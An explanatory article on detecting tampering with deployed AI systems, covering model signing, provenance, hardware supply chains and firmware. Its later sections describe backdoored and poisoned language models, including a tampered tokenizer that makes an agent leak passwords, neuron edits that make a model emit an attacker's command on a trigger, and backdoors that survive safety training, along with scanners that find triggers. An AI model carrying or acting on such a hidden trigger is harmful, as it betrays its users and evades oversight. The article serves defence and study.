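# Detecting tampering with deployed AI systems: software integrity checks and hardware supply-chain attacks

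## What can be altered in a deployed AI system, and by whom

Tampering with an AI system means making unauthorised changes to its software after the developer has released it, or to its hardware after the manufacturer has built it. Developers test a model before release, and customers often test it again before relying on it, but those tests cover one version of the software running on one kind of machine. If somebody later replaces the model's files, edits the program that runs it or solders an extra component to the circuit board, the test results no longer describe the system in use, even though it may still answer most questions exactly as before. Detecting tampering means comparing the system's current state with a record of what it should be. This is easy for some parts and close to impossible for others, and it fails if the person who changed the system could also change the record.

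Suppose a company serves a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, from a single rack of servers in a data centre, and a warehouse robot runs a smaller model on its own embedded computer. The rack is an NVIDIA GB300 NVL72. According to Lenovo Press, its 72 GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic, share one internal network and work as a single machine. The rack is behind locked doors and its administrators mostly work on it over a network, while anyone on the warehouse floor can touch the robot.

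### The alterable parts, from top to bottom

In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States divide what an attacker can reach into learned models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environment and hardware. They argue that an attacker who already has access to the computer will often find it easier to alter the AI component directly than to craft the mathematically optimised inputs that most academic work on attacking AI studies. A finer division is more useful for checking a system, because different people look after each part.

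The weights, at the top of the stack, are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) warns that changes to a few weights may have little noticeable effect but, past some threshold, may shift the model's behaviour dramatically. The coalition, an industry group, is particularly concerned about insiders who can write to the storage that holds the files and who may leave few forensic traces.

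A deployed model also relies on several files much smaller than its weights. The tokenizer is the table used to split text into the numbered pieces a model reads. Adapters are small add-on sets of weights that specialise a model for one task. The system prompt is the instruction that the operator places before every conversation. The settings control, among other things, how much randomness the answers contain and which filters screen them. A one-line edit to the system prompt can change what every customer receives without changing any weights. The filters matter as much, because an attacker who controlled them could, as the Coalition for Secure AI observes, switch off protections for chosen users only while the monitoring looked normal.

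Attackers can also alter the serving code, which loads the weights and passes requests to them, or the libraries it depends on. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which attackers compromised installations of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, without changing PyTorch's own code. The attackers published a malicious package under the same name as one of its components, and people who installed the nightly test version received that package instead of the real one. It collected user names, system settings and files from their home directories.

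The libraries in turn rely on the operating system and on the drivers, which let software use the GPUs. For the GB300 rack, NVIDIA's *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents* lists the exact versions the company tested together, such as driver 580.126.20 with DGX OS 7.4.0. Whoever controls the operating system can ordinarily read and rewrite the memory of every program running on it, including the model.

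Firmware is low-level software stored on a device's own chips. It starts before the operating system and continues to run underneath it. A network card, for example, has its own small program for moving data in and out, and reinstalling the server's operating system does not change that program. NVIDIA's list for the rack has more than a dozen firmware images, covering the GPUs, the BIOS (the program that starts the server), the network cards, the switches that join the GPUs, and the power shelves, which come from two suppliers.

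A server's management controller is a small separate computer that lets staff control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. NVIDIA instructs customers to have an administrator account on this controller before they update the rack's compute trays. For its related B200 servers, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes updating over the controller's network interface. Anyone with the account's password can therefore replace firmware, the software that runs beneath everything else on the server, without entering the building. NVIDIA signs the update packages, which limits what an intruder could install. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, advises operators to enforce signed firmware and to put management traffic on a separate network with its own logins and audit trail.

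Someone with physical access to the hardware can replace a network card or memory module with a counterfeit, or add an implant (an extra component) to a board. The memory is also exposed to attacks that alter the weights while the model is running. The chips themselves could contain a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuits, which would be invisible to all the software running on them.

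The robot has the same layers, plus the cameras and other sensors its model depends on. Smith and Ingram point out that altering an input sensor, or the code that prepares its readings, can skew a model's output. An attacker who did this would not need access to the weights.

### Who has access, stage by stage

The model and the hardware have separate supply chains until installation. The model passes from a training team to a fine-tuning team to a deployment team, and the Coalition for Secure AI notes that it is usually kept in different storage between teams. The hardware supply chain is longer and involves more companies. NVIDIA designs the GPUs, but a contract foundry makes them and other firms build the boards and racks.

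| Stage | Who has access | What lies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers; suppliers of licensed circuit blocks and design software | The circuits, before any chip exists |
| Fabrication | The foundry; packaging and testing firms | The chips |
| Assembly | Board makers and contract manufacturers | Boards, memory, network cards, the first load of firmware |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses, customs, resellers | The whole machine, switched off |
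| Installation | Data-centre technicians, the vendor's engineers, the company's administrators | All hardware, first passwords, firmware, operating system |
| Operation | Administrators, the model team, any hosting provider, software suppliers through their updates, intruders with stolen logins | Everything from the weights down to the firmware |
| Repair | Field engineers, off-site repair depots | Boards, cards and memory, with firmware already on the replacement parts |
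| Upgrade | The same people, and the makers of the new version | The replaced layer, and the record of what is approved |
| Resale | The previous owner, brokers, refurbishers | The whole machine, often without the maker's knowledge |

People with access to an AI system may still lack the means to alter it. An administrator needs only write permission to replace a weights file, but altering a GPU's circuits in a useful way takes the design data, a foundry's equipment and a lot of time. The largest number of people have a chance to tamper with a system while it is in operation, and many of them can do so remotely, but a well-run network logs what they do. Fewer people have the chance during shipping, repair and resale, but they can physically handle the machine while it is switched off and recording nothing.

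Physical access matters even more for the robot, because it may go back to a depot for service several times in its life, and its customer's employees, cleaners and visitors walk past it daily.

### Hashes, signatures and what they are compared with

Most checks on the software layers use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 method turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. It also turns a 500-gigabyte weights file into 64 characters, so a company can check the whole file against a single line of text.

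A hash does not show who created it, so an intruder who replaced the weights could also post a new hash that matches the replacements. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved a particular hash. If the model's developer signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has, the company can verify the signature with the matching public key, and the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

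A reference value is the approved record that the checker compares the system with. For the weights it is a hash; for a circuit board it may be a parts list or a photograph. For much of the rack's firmware, NVIDIA supplies a signed file of reference values for each release, in the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) format. It also supplies certificates and public keys for verifying some of these files. Reference values go out of date when the system is updated. Between release 1.0.6 of the GB300 software and release 1.0.10, which appears in NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), the versions changed for the servers' management controller, the BIOS, the network cards and the switches' operating system. A company that updated its rack but not its reference values would find mismatches nearly everywhere, even if no one had tampered with the rack.

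If a compromised machine computes the hash, it could simply return the old, correct value. Anyone relying on a machine's reports about itself therefore has to assume that one small piece of hardware, the root of trust, is sound. In the GB300 rack, this is a dedicated component that NVIDIA calls the external root of trust (EROT). Much of its merit is that its firmware is small enough for engineers to examine far more thoroughly than the management controller's. NVIDIA's manual for its rack switches lists the EROT firmware at about 225 kilobytes and the management controller's at 65 megabytes. The EROT can still be altered, since its firmware arrives in the same update bundles as the other firmware.

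### Flaws from before release, and cases on the line

All of these comparisons are made against an approved version, so they are only as good as that version. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that checksums (a kind of hash) and digital signatures verify data against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. If a disgruntled administrator replaces the company's weights with a subtly retrained copy, the hash will no longer match. But if a contractor slipped poisoned examples into the training data a year earlier, so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears, the developer will have released and signed the compromised model, and every hash will match for as long as the company uses it. Hashes will also match if the approved firmware contains an accidental programming error. These defects are serious, but they are not tampering, and finding them requires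 testing and inspecting the approved version itself.

Whether a change counts as tampering depends on when it was made and whether it was authorised, and either can be unclear. Timing is unclear when a foundry departs from the designer's circuits without authorisation. The change happens before the chip is finished, so the chip never existed in an unaltered form. It still makes sense to treat this as tampering, because somebody could in principle compare the chip with the approved design.

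Authorisation is less clear when others run or convert the software. A hosting provider may adjust its serving configuration without notice or the customer's permission, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that this can change a model's behaviour in ways the customer cannot detect. The robot's manufacturer will probably have shrunk the model to fit, rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8 or fewer, so the file on board legitimately differs from the one the developer released and should be checked against the hash of the converted file. A file can match that hash and still be compromised, even if the manufacturer approved every step. Smith and Ingram cite research in which an attacker prepares a model in advance so that the rounding itself triggers the bad behaviour.

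Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War have publicly disputed whether a developer can alter a model after deployment. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Secretary of War formally declared its models a supply-chain risk. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the department argued that the company might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations. Anthropic replied, according to Axios's *Anthropic* (2026), that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see it, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch".

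According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, still upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one in September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute concerns the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that using training to build restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A month earlier, a California court had ruled for Anthropic under a different statute, which requires an "adversary".

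The D.C. Circuit therefore reads supply-chain risk to include choices that a developer makes openly before release, which are not tampering in the usual security sense. Comparing hashes could not have settled the case, because the restrictions were part of the approved version.

### Why governments now care

Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly depend on models that private companies train on hardware that passes through many countries. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks including insider threats, counterfeit parts and adversarial tampering. Its definition of the technology mentions source code, model weights, training data and evaluation software. The section covers hardware only through its reference to counterfeit parts.

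Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) requires the defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which personnel depend for their missions. An agency could therefore be in breach if a vendor is able to do any of these things, even if nobody has altered anything.

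How strict the rule is depends on which verbs the phrase about knowledge and approval applies to. If it applies to all of them, a vendor may keep the power to switch off or change a system, provided it can never do so without that knowledge and approval. If it applies only to "materially modify", the vendor may not keep any power to switch the system off. On either reading, modification is the harder case in practice, because a vendor that supplies updates necessarily has some power to modify the system. A contract can forbid secret changes, but a government needs some means of detecting them to know whether one has happened.

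The memorandum leaves others to develop that means. It gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard testing methods, including methods for "conformity verification" of high-security AI systems. A separate strategy, due on the same date, was to set baseline security practices. The memorandum defines AI security as protection across the whole technology stack, expressly including chips, servers and networking, so a method that examined only weights and code would not satisfy that definition. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year at a time.

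## Signing models and code so that later changes show

Weights and code are the part of the technology stack that already has a standard tamper check. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its software for signing models. OpenSSF has since turned the signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, which engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer introduced.

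To sign a model, the developer runs a program that hashes every file in the model's directory and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file name with its hash. The program signs the manifest with the developer's private key, and the developer publishes the signature file alongside the model. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signature file is separate from the model's files, so the method works for any model format and leaves the model unchanged.

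The customer's program first checks that the manifest has a valid signature from the developer. It then hashes the files on the customer's disk and compares the results with the manifest, and it should load the model only if they all match. The customer has to specify whose signature to accept, because a program that accepted any valid signature would also accept an intruder's. In *Signature verification*, for example, IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

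The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signature over a list of all the file hashes, rather than a separate signature for each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and each file would still pass. Listing a hash for each file also lets a computer hash many files at once, and lets a customer who needs only some files check only those.

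### One changed byte in a terabyte

Suppose the model on the company's rack is one terabyte, split into 200 weights files, or shards, of 5 gigabytes each. It also has a 10-megabyte tokenizer and a few small settings files. The manifest has just over 200 entries. A program that hashes 2 gigabytes per second needs 2.5 seconds for each shard and about 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes, for the whole model.

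If an intruder changes one byte in shard 137 of a 200-shard model with 500 billion two-byte weights, the model will very probably answer as it did before, but the shard's hash will be completely different. The program will report shard 137 as the only mismatch. The check doesn't show which byte changed, or whether an intruder or a failing disk changed it. The OpenSSF software can also hash large files in pieces, 1 gigabyte each by default, which would narrow the search to a thousandth of the model.

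An intruder who edits the manifest to match the altered files would invalidate the developer's signature. The intruder could instead delete the signature file, but the altered model would then load only if the company's software accepts unsigned models.

The company restores the shard, and the intruder then changes one entry in the tokenizer. The tokenizer file is a hundred thousand times smaller than the model, but the hash mismatch is just as clear. A program that hashes the small files first would find the mismatch within milliseconds.

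### Files that the signature does not cover

If the developer had signed only the weights, every hash would still match after the tokenizer was altered, and the program would report success. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes a realistic attack of this kind, in which researchers at HiddenLayer changed a single string in a tokenizer file and left the weights alone. An AI agent using the model could then leak passwords or run commands that the model had never produced, while its conversation looked normal. HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner that would catch this. A signature over all the files would catch it, as long as the publisher's own tokenizer was sound.

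The OpenSSF software normally fails a model if its directory contains a file not listed in the manifest. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore such files, according to the project's release notes, Sigstore's *Releases*. That version also records which files the signer chose to skip and automatically skips them during verification. A customer who sees "verified" should therefore also check the list of skipped files.

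Adapters are easy to miss when signing a model because they are often stored outside its directory. One base model may serve many customers, each with their own adapter. An intruder who swaps an adapter changes the model's answers without touching anything the base model's signature covers. Each adapter needs its own signature and a record of the base model it belongs to.

Teams tend to leave settings files and prompt templates unsigned because these files change often and each change would require a new signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through these files when a defender has signed only the weights or the packaged program. The paper acknowledges that signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but reports that users of public model-sharing sites rarely do so. A company could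 put its settings and system prompt in a second, small manifest that the operations team signs at each change, so that editing a filter would not require hashing a terabyte of data again.

The developer's signature does not cover the robot's model either, because the manufacturer's rounding produced a different file. The manufacturer can sign the converted file, but this proves only who published it, since someone who altered the file during conversion could sign it too (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). To show that the converted file came from the signed weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

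Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the most downloaded collections of converted models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. None recorded enough about the conversion, but often little was missing. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary x86 processors after supplying two details that the publishers had left out: a compiler setting that affects rounding, and a list of the precision used for each part of the model. The robot's manufacturer could easily record both.

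### Long-lived keys or short-lived certificates

A developer can sign with a long-lived key, a secret kept for years. This works without an internet connection and fits the certificate systems that large companies already run. The key can be stored in a hardware device that signs on request and never releases it. If the key is stored as an ordinary file instead, anyone who copies it can sign altered models in the developer's name until somebody notices.

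Hugging Face has let developers sign with a long-lived key for some time, but Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues report in the Google paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024) that few did. They suspect that managing the keys was too much work.

Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The developer, or the automated pipeline that trains the model, logs in with an existing account from a provider such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a newly made key and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that Sigstore can add to but cannot secretly delete from. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log entry lets customers verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

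An attacker who breaks in a day after signing finds no usable key. But the developer's account now matters as much as the key did, because anyone who takes it over can sign as the developer. Customers also have to trust Sigstore's own keys and the companies that manage the logins.

### A public or a private log

A public log of signatures can expose misuse that the developer would otherwise never hear about. If a rogue employee signs an altered model in the company's name, anybody can see the entry. This helps only if somebody checks the log, and Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the signing software, tells signers to watch for entries under their own identity.

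Public log entries also reveal which person or pipeline signed something and when, which a company may want to keep quiet before a launch. In interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Sigstore users described the log as both a major advantage and a significant concern. They also complained that it did not work on networks cut off from the internet. Some were setting up private copies of Sigstore and found the documentation out of date.

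A developer that publishes its weights has little to keep secret and should probably use the public log. An armed force running models on an isolated network needs a private log or conventional keys. The operator of a private log could rewrite it, so a second organisation should keep a copy.

### When to check

Checking a model while it downloads adds less time than checking it afterwards. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed both methods with a 140-gigabyte test file, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the whole file had to be read from disk again. The test machine's disk was slow, at about 125 megabytes per second, so hashing could easily keep up. On a faster connection, hashing could become the bottleneck.

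A check at download does not detect later changes to the file. In Kliukovkin's design for KServe, a widely used system for running models, another program on the same machine could alter the files after the check, and the check does not run again if only the model's main program restarts. Checking at deployment catches changes made in the company's storage since the download. Checking at every load also catches changes made between restarts, which matters for a rack that may run for months.

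If hashing the model takes 500 seconds at every load, engineers will be tempted to skip the check. Eight parallel hashing processes would cut the time to about a minute if the storage could keep up. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) hashed models on the GPU as they loaded, up to 269 times faster than their comparison program on an ordinary processor. In their example, the ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash a model of 1.6 billion weights. That is well below the company's 2 gigabytes per second, so the company's gain would probably be smaller. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking before every use because insiders can access the files after they arrive, and they cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

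Whenever the check runs, a failure has to stop the model from loading. Kliukovkin's design blocks the model on any error, including a missing signature file or a crash in the checking program, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. This also lets the attacker keep the service from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this, which seems right for most uses, though a hospital or an air-defence unit would want a verified spare copy at hand.

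The checking program can also be wrong. According to the project's release notes, the command-line tool in version 1.0 of the OpenSSF software could report a failed verification as passed, and the developers fixed this in version 1.0.1. A company should occasionally give its checker a model with one altered byte and confirm that the model does not load.

### What provenance adds

A signature shows which files the developer approved. Provenance is a signed record of who built the model, from what inputs and by what process. If an insider swaps the weights after training but before the release team signs them, the release signature will still be valid. But if the training system signed its own record as soon as it finished, the hash in that record will not match the released files. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and again at publication.

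These records are usually in-toto statements, which identify one or more files by their hashes and attach a claim to them. The claim may be as simple as "these are the approved files", which is all that an OpenSSF model signature contains. It may also list the training data, code and computers used, or give a test score. Because each statement includes the files' hashes, reusing one model's test score for another creates a visible mismatch.

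Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines levels of trust in a record of how software was built. At level 1 the record exists, but the developer may have written it by hand. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps its signing key from the people and programs whose work it builds, so a dishonest developer would have to break into the service to forge a record. Some papers, including *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), still describe an older version with a fourth level, which required two people to review every change.

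The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows why the higher levels matter. Intruders altered the process SolarWinds used to build its network-management software, and the company then signed and shipped the result. The attackers did not need the signing key, although the Coalition for Secure AI cites the case as an example of a leaked one. A record from a separate, well-protected build service would have made their job much harder.

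Outsiders can also check ordinary code by rebuilding the program and comparing the results. Over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, are now identical when built twice, according to figures that Liu and Tsai cite. This check is impractical for a large model because training costs too much to repeat, and repeating it would not normally give the same weights. Trust in a model's provenance therefore depends on the signer's claims and on how hard it would have been for the signer to lie.

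Libraries can carry the same kind of record. ONNX, a project that maintains a common format for exchanging models, publishes signed records for its Python packages, so users can confirm that the project's own build system made and published the packages. In the PyTorch case of 2022, an installer that required the project's signature would have rejected the malicious package.

### Turning records into decisions

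A signed record offers protection only if a person or program acts on it. In the three stages the coalition describes, an organisation first signs its models, then links each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and finally writes rules that software enforces automatically, such as refusing any model trained on data from an unapproved source. Customers should check the signer's identity against these rules before they check the files.

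*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, adapter, dataset and software package must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate verifies signatures and provenance, scans for hidden code and rejects file formats that can run programs when opened. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the item and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in an unsafe format, and the gate quarantines it and lists what the team would need to supply. If the team then opens the model in an isolated test environment and the model tries to contact an outside computer, the gate blocks it.

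Quarantining unsigned models makes sense for a company taking in public models, since rejecting them would exclude many harmless ones. It makes less sense for a production rack, where a missing signature on a model that had one yesterday is a serious warning. Tan and colleagues have published a design and a test plan but no results yet, so it is unknown how many harmless models the gate would hold up.

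### Old versions, stolen keys and revocation

A signature remains valid after its model goes out of date. Suppose the company replaced version 6 of its model with version 7 because version 6 gave dangerous answers to certain questions. An intruder with access to the storage could put back all the version 6 files, including the manifest and signature, and they would pass the check because every hash matches and the signature is genuine. The intruder could also substitute a different model that the same developer had signed.

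Kliukovkin's design counters this by specifying the model and, where possible, the version that the company expects. The company can also store the hash of version 7's manifest in its deployment record and refuse anything else. An intruder would then have to change that record as well, so the people who can edit it should not also manage the storage. The company would not learn from either method that version 8 exists and fixes a flaw in version 7. For that, the developer would have to publish signed statements of the current version, each expiring after a few days. Software-update systems have used such statements for years, but Kliukovkin lists the problem as open for models.

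A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign an altered model and every check will pass. The developer has to revoke the key by telling all customers to stop trusting it. Genuine models signed with it also become suspect, unless an independent timestamp shows that the developer signed them before the theft. The robot may go months without an internet connection, and it will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it receives the revocation. Keeping the key in a hardware device stops a thief from copying it, but an intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to get a model signed.

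Sigstore certificates expire almost immediately, so there is little to revoke, but a signature made from a hijacked account remains valid. The developer can find the false entries in the log and must then tell customers to reject those hashes. Customers who pinned the hash of the version they wanted would not have accepted the false model.

### How many models carry signatures

There seems to be no published count of how many models are signed or how many customers check the signatures. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the Coalition for Secure AI calls NGC the first major model hub to do this at scale. IBM signs its Granite models, and Red Hat offers the signing software to its customers as a preview. These are large publishers, but Hugging Face alone hosts nearly three million public models.

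Records of how models were made are even rarer. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in the site's data fields, and 29.6% named the model they were built from. Publishers did not have to sign these declarations.

Verification appears to lag behind signing. NVIDIA's packaged software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step for the customer. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcing signatures on models as they download was still manual, and that the automatic check proposed for KServe was awaiting approval. Sigstore offers an add-on for Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run software on groups of servers, that can stop a model with a bad signature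 from starting, but administrators have to install it and choose which models it covers.

Customers who use a model over the internet have no model files to hash. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not a model's answers. Sharif adds that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version. These customers have to rely on the provider's checks or on evidence from the machine that runs the model.

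## When the signed version is itself malicious

A file that was already malicious when its developer signed it will pass every signature check, and the valid signature can delay its discovery. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, notes that the libraries used in the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months partly because they carried a valid certificate.

### Malicious releases that passed the checks

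SolarWinds sold network-management software to governments and large companies. Intruders attacked the machine that compiled its source code into a program computers can run. Whenever that machine built the product, the intruders' software swapped one source file for an altered copy, then put the original back. The stored source code was unchanged, so programmers reviewing it saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed them from March 2020 onwards. The security company FireEye exposed the attack that December while investigating a break-in on its own network, which began after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The US cyber security agency attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight*.

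An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz, a data-compression tool found in most versions of Linux, until its overstretched sole maintainer agreed to share control. The preparation took three years according to Just Security, and about two according to Tanveer (2026) in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. Early in 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on other people's servers. Much of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and the instruction that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public code repository. The signature on the archive was genuine, because Jia Tan had the right to make releases. Automated security tools missed the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and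 taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly the test versions of a few Linux distributions.

In March 2026, attackers targeted LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use many companies' AI models through a single interface and that developers download millions of times a day. They had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system ran, and used it to steal the project's publishing credentials. They then uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. PyPI's hashes matched the malicious files because PyPI computes them from whatever the account holder uploads. A developer discovered the malware when a bug in it made a computer run out of memory, and PyPI withdrew the versions within hours.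 Users who had pinned an earlier version by its hash never received them.

Provenance records might not have exposed attacks like these. Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* describes attackers who compromised packages from AsyncAPI, a project for documenting how programs exchange messages, and spread malware through trusted automated build workflows. A provenance record from such a workflow would correctly identify the project and the build service.

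### Rebuilding from source and sharing control

A build is reproducible if the same source code produces an identical program every time, as it now does for most Debian packages. If an attacker controls only the developer's build machine, independent parties who rebuild such a program will get a different result from the developer's. Rebuilding would have exposed the SolarWinds change, but only the company could have done it because its source code was private. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. Rebuilding LiteLLM from its public code would also have shown a mismatch, because that code had no versions corresponding to the malicious ones.

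The xz case is harder because anyone who rebuilt from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor byte for byte. Rebuilding from the public repository would have left it out, but release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference between the two would not by itself have looked suspicious.

Some projects also require a second person to approve every change. This makes it much harder for a lone insider to make secret changes, but it might not have helped much at xz, where one of the two maintainers was the attacker and few reviewers would have tried to decipher compressed test files. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would have shown xz as an ordinary entry. For the most critical defence systems, Just Security therefore recommends that the government offices buying them also examine who controls each open-source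 project and where its contributors' loyalties may lie. Such reviews depend heavily on judgement, though in xz's case the messages pressing its maintainer to share control were on a public mailing list.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Everyone who rebuilds a program relies on a compiler, and the compiler may be corrupt. Ken Thompson described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose a compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that handles logins. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would see the instruction to do so. But an earlier version of a compiler usually compiles the next one, so the attacker can add a second instruction that makes the compiler insert both instructions whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then delete both from the source code, and the corrupt compiler will still turn the clean source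 code into another corrupt compiler, as will each later version.

Reviewers would then find nothing wrong in the source code of either the login program or the compiler. Independent parties who used this compiler would get identical binaries, all with the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. The method, diverse double-compiling, tests a suspect compiler, A, using its source code, S, and an unrelated compiler, T. The checker first compiles S with T to produce a program, B. The bytes of B differ from those of A because T translates code in its own way, but B should behave the same way as A because both are translations of S. The checker then compiles S with B to produce C. If A is clean and was itself made by compiling S with A, then A and B must turn S into the same bytes, so C will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's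 trick, C will lack it and the two will differ.

T can be slow, old or even faulty, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trick aimed at A. The method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, because otherwise C could differ from an honest A. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, which people still have to read.

### Why weights are different

These remedies all depend on source code that somebody can read and recompile. Weights have no equivalent, since outsiders cannot practically repeat the training. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes weights as opaque files in which a compromised model is hard to tell from a sound one without deep analysis. A backdoor in a model is a learned rule that stays inactive until a particular trigger, such as a phrase, date or topic, appears in the input. If somebody adds a backdoor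 before signing, the model still passes every hash check. An attacker may also divide a backdoor between the model and the chip, so that neither looks wrong alone.

Adding a backdoor can be cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security company Semgrep, spent about an hour and under $100 retraining a freely downloadable model so that it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

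An attacker with write access to the weights may not need to retrain the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports a technique called Lazarus that altered fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. An altered model with 8 billion weights produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those without it. A larger altered model, tested without the trigger, completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

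Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that backdoors survived several kinds of ordinary safety training. In their experiments, training a model against attempts to provoke the bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect.

### Scanners that look for the trigger

The most fully tested recent scanner comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on poisoned examples memorise those examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these repeat training text, including examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner picks out recurring strings, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its next words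 become much more predictable, and its answer differs from the one it would give without the string. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring strings sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger by repeating one hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that responded by writing insecure code. It needed only part of the trigger in many cases, because approximate versions often worked too. In one case it found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in so small a test. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, compared with 500 billion for the company's model. Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves.

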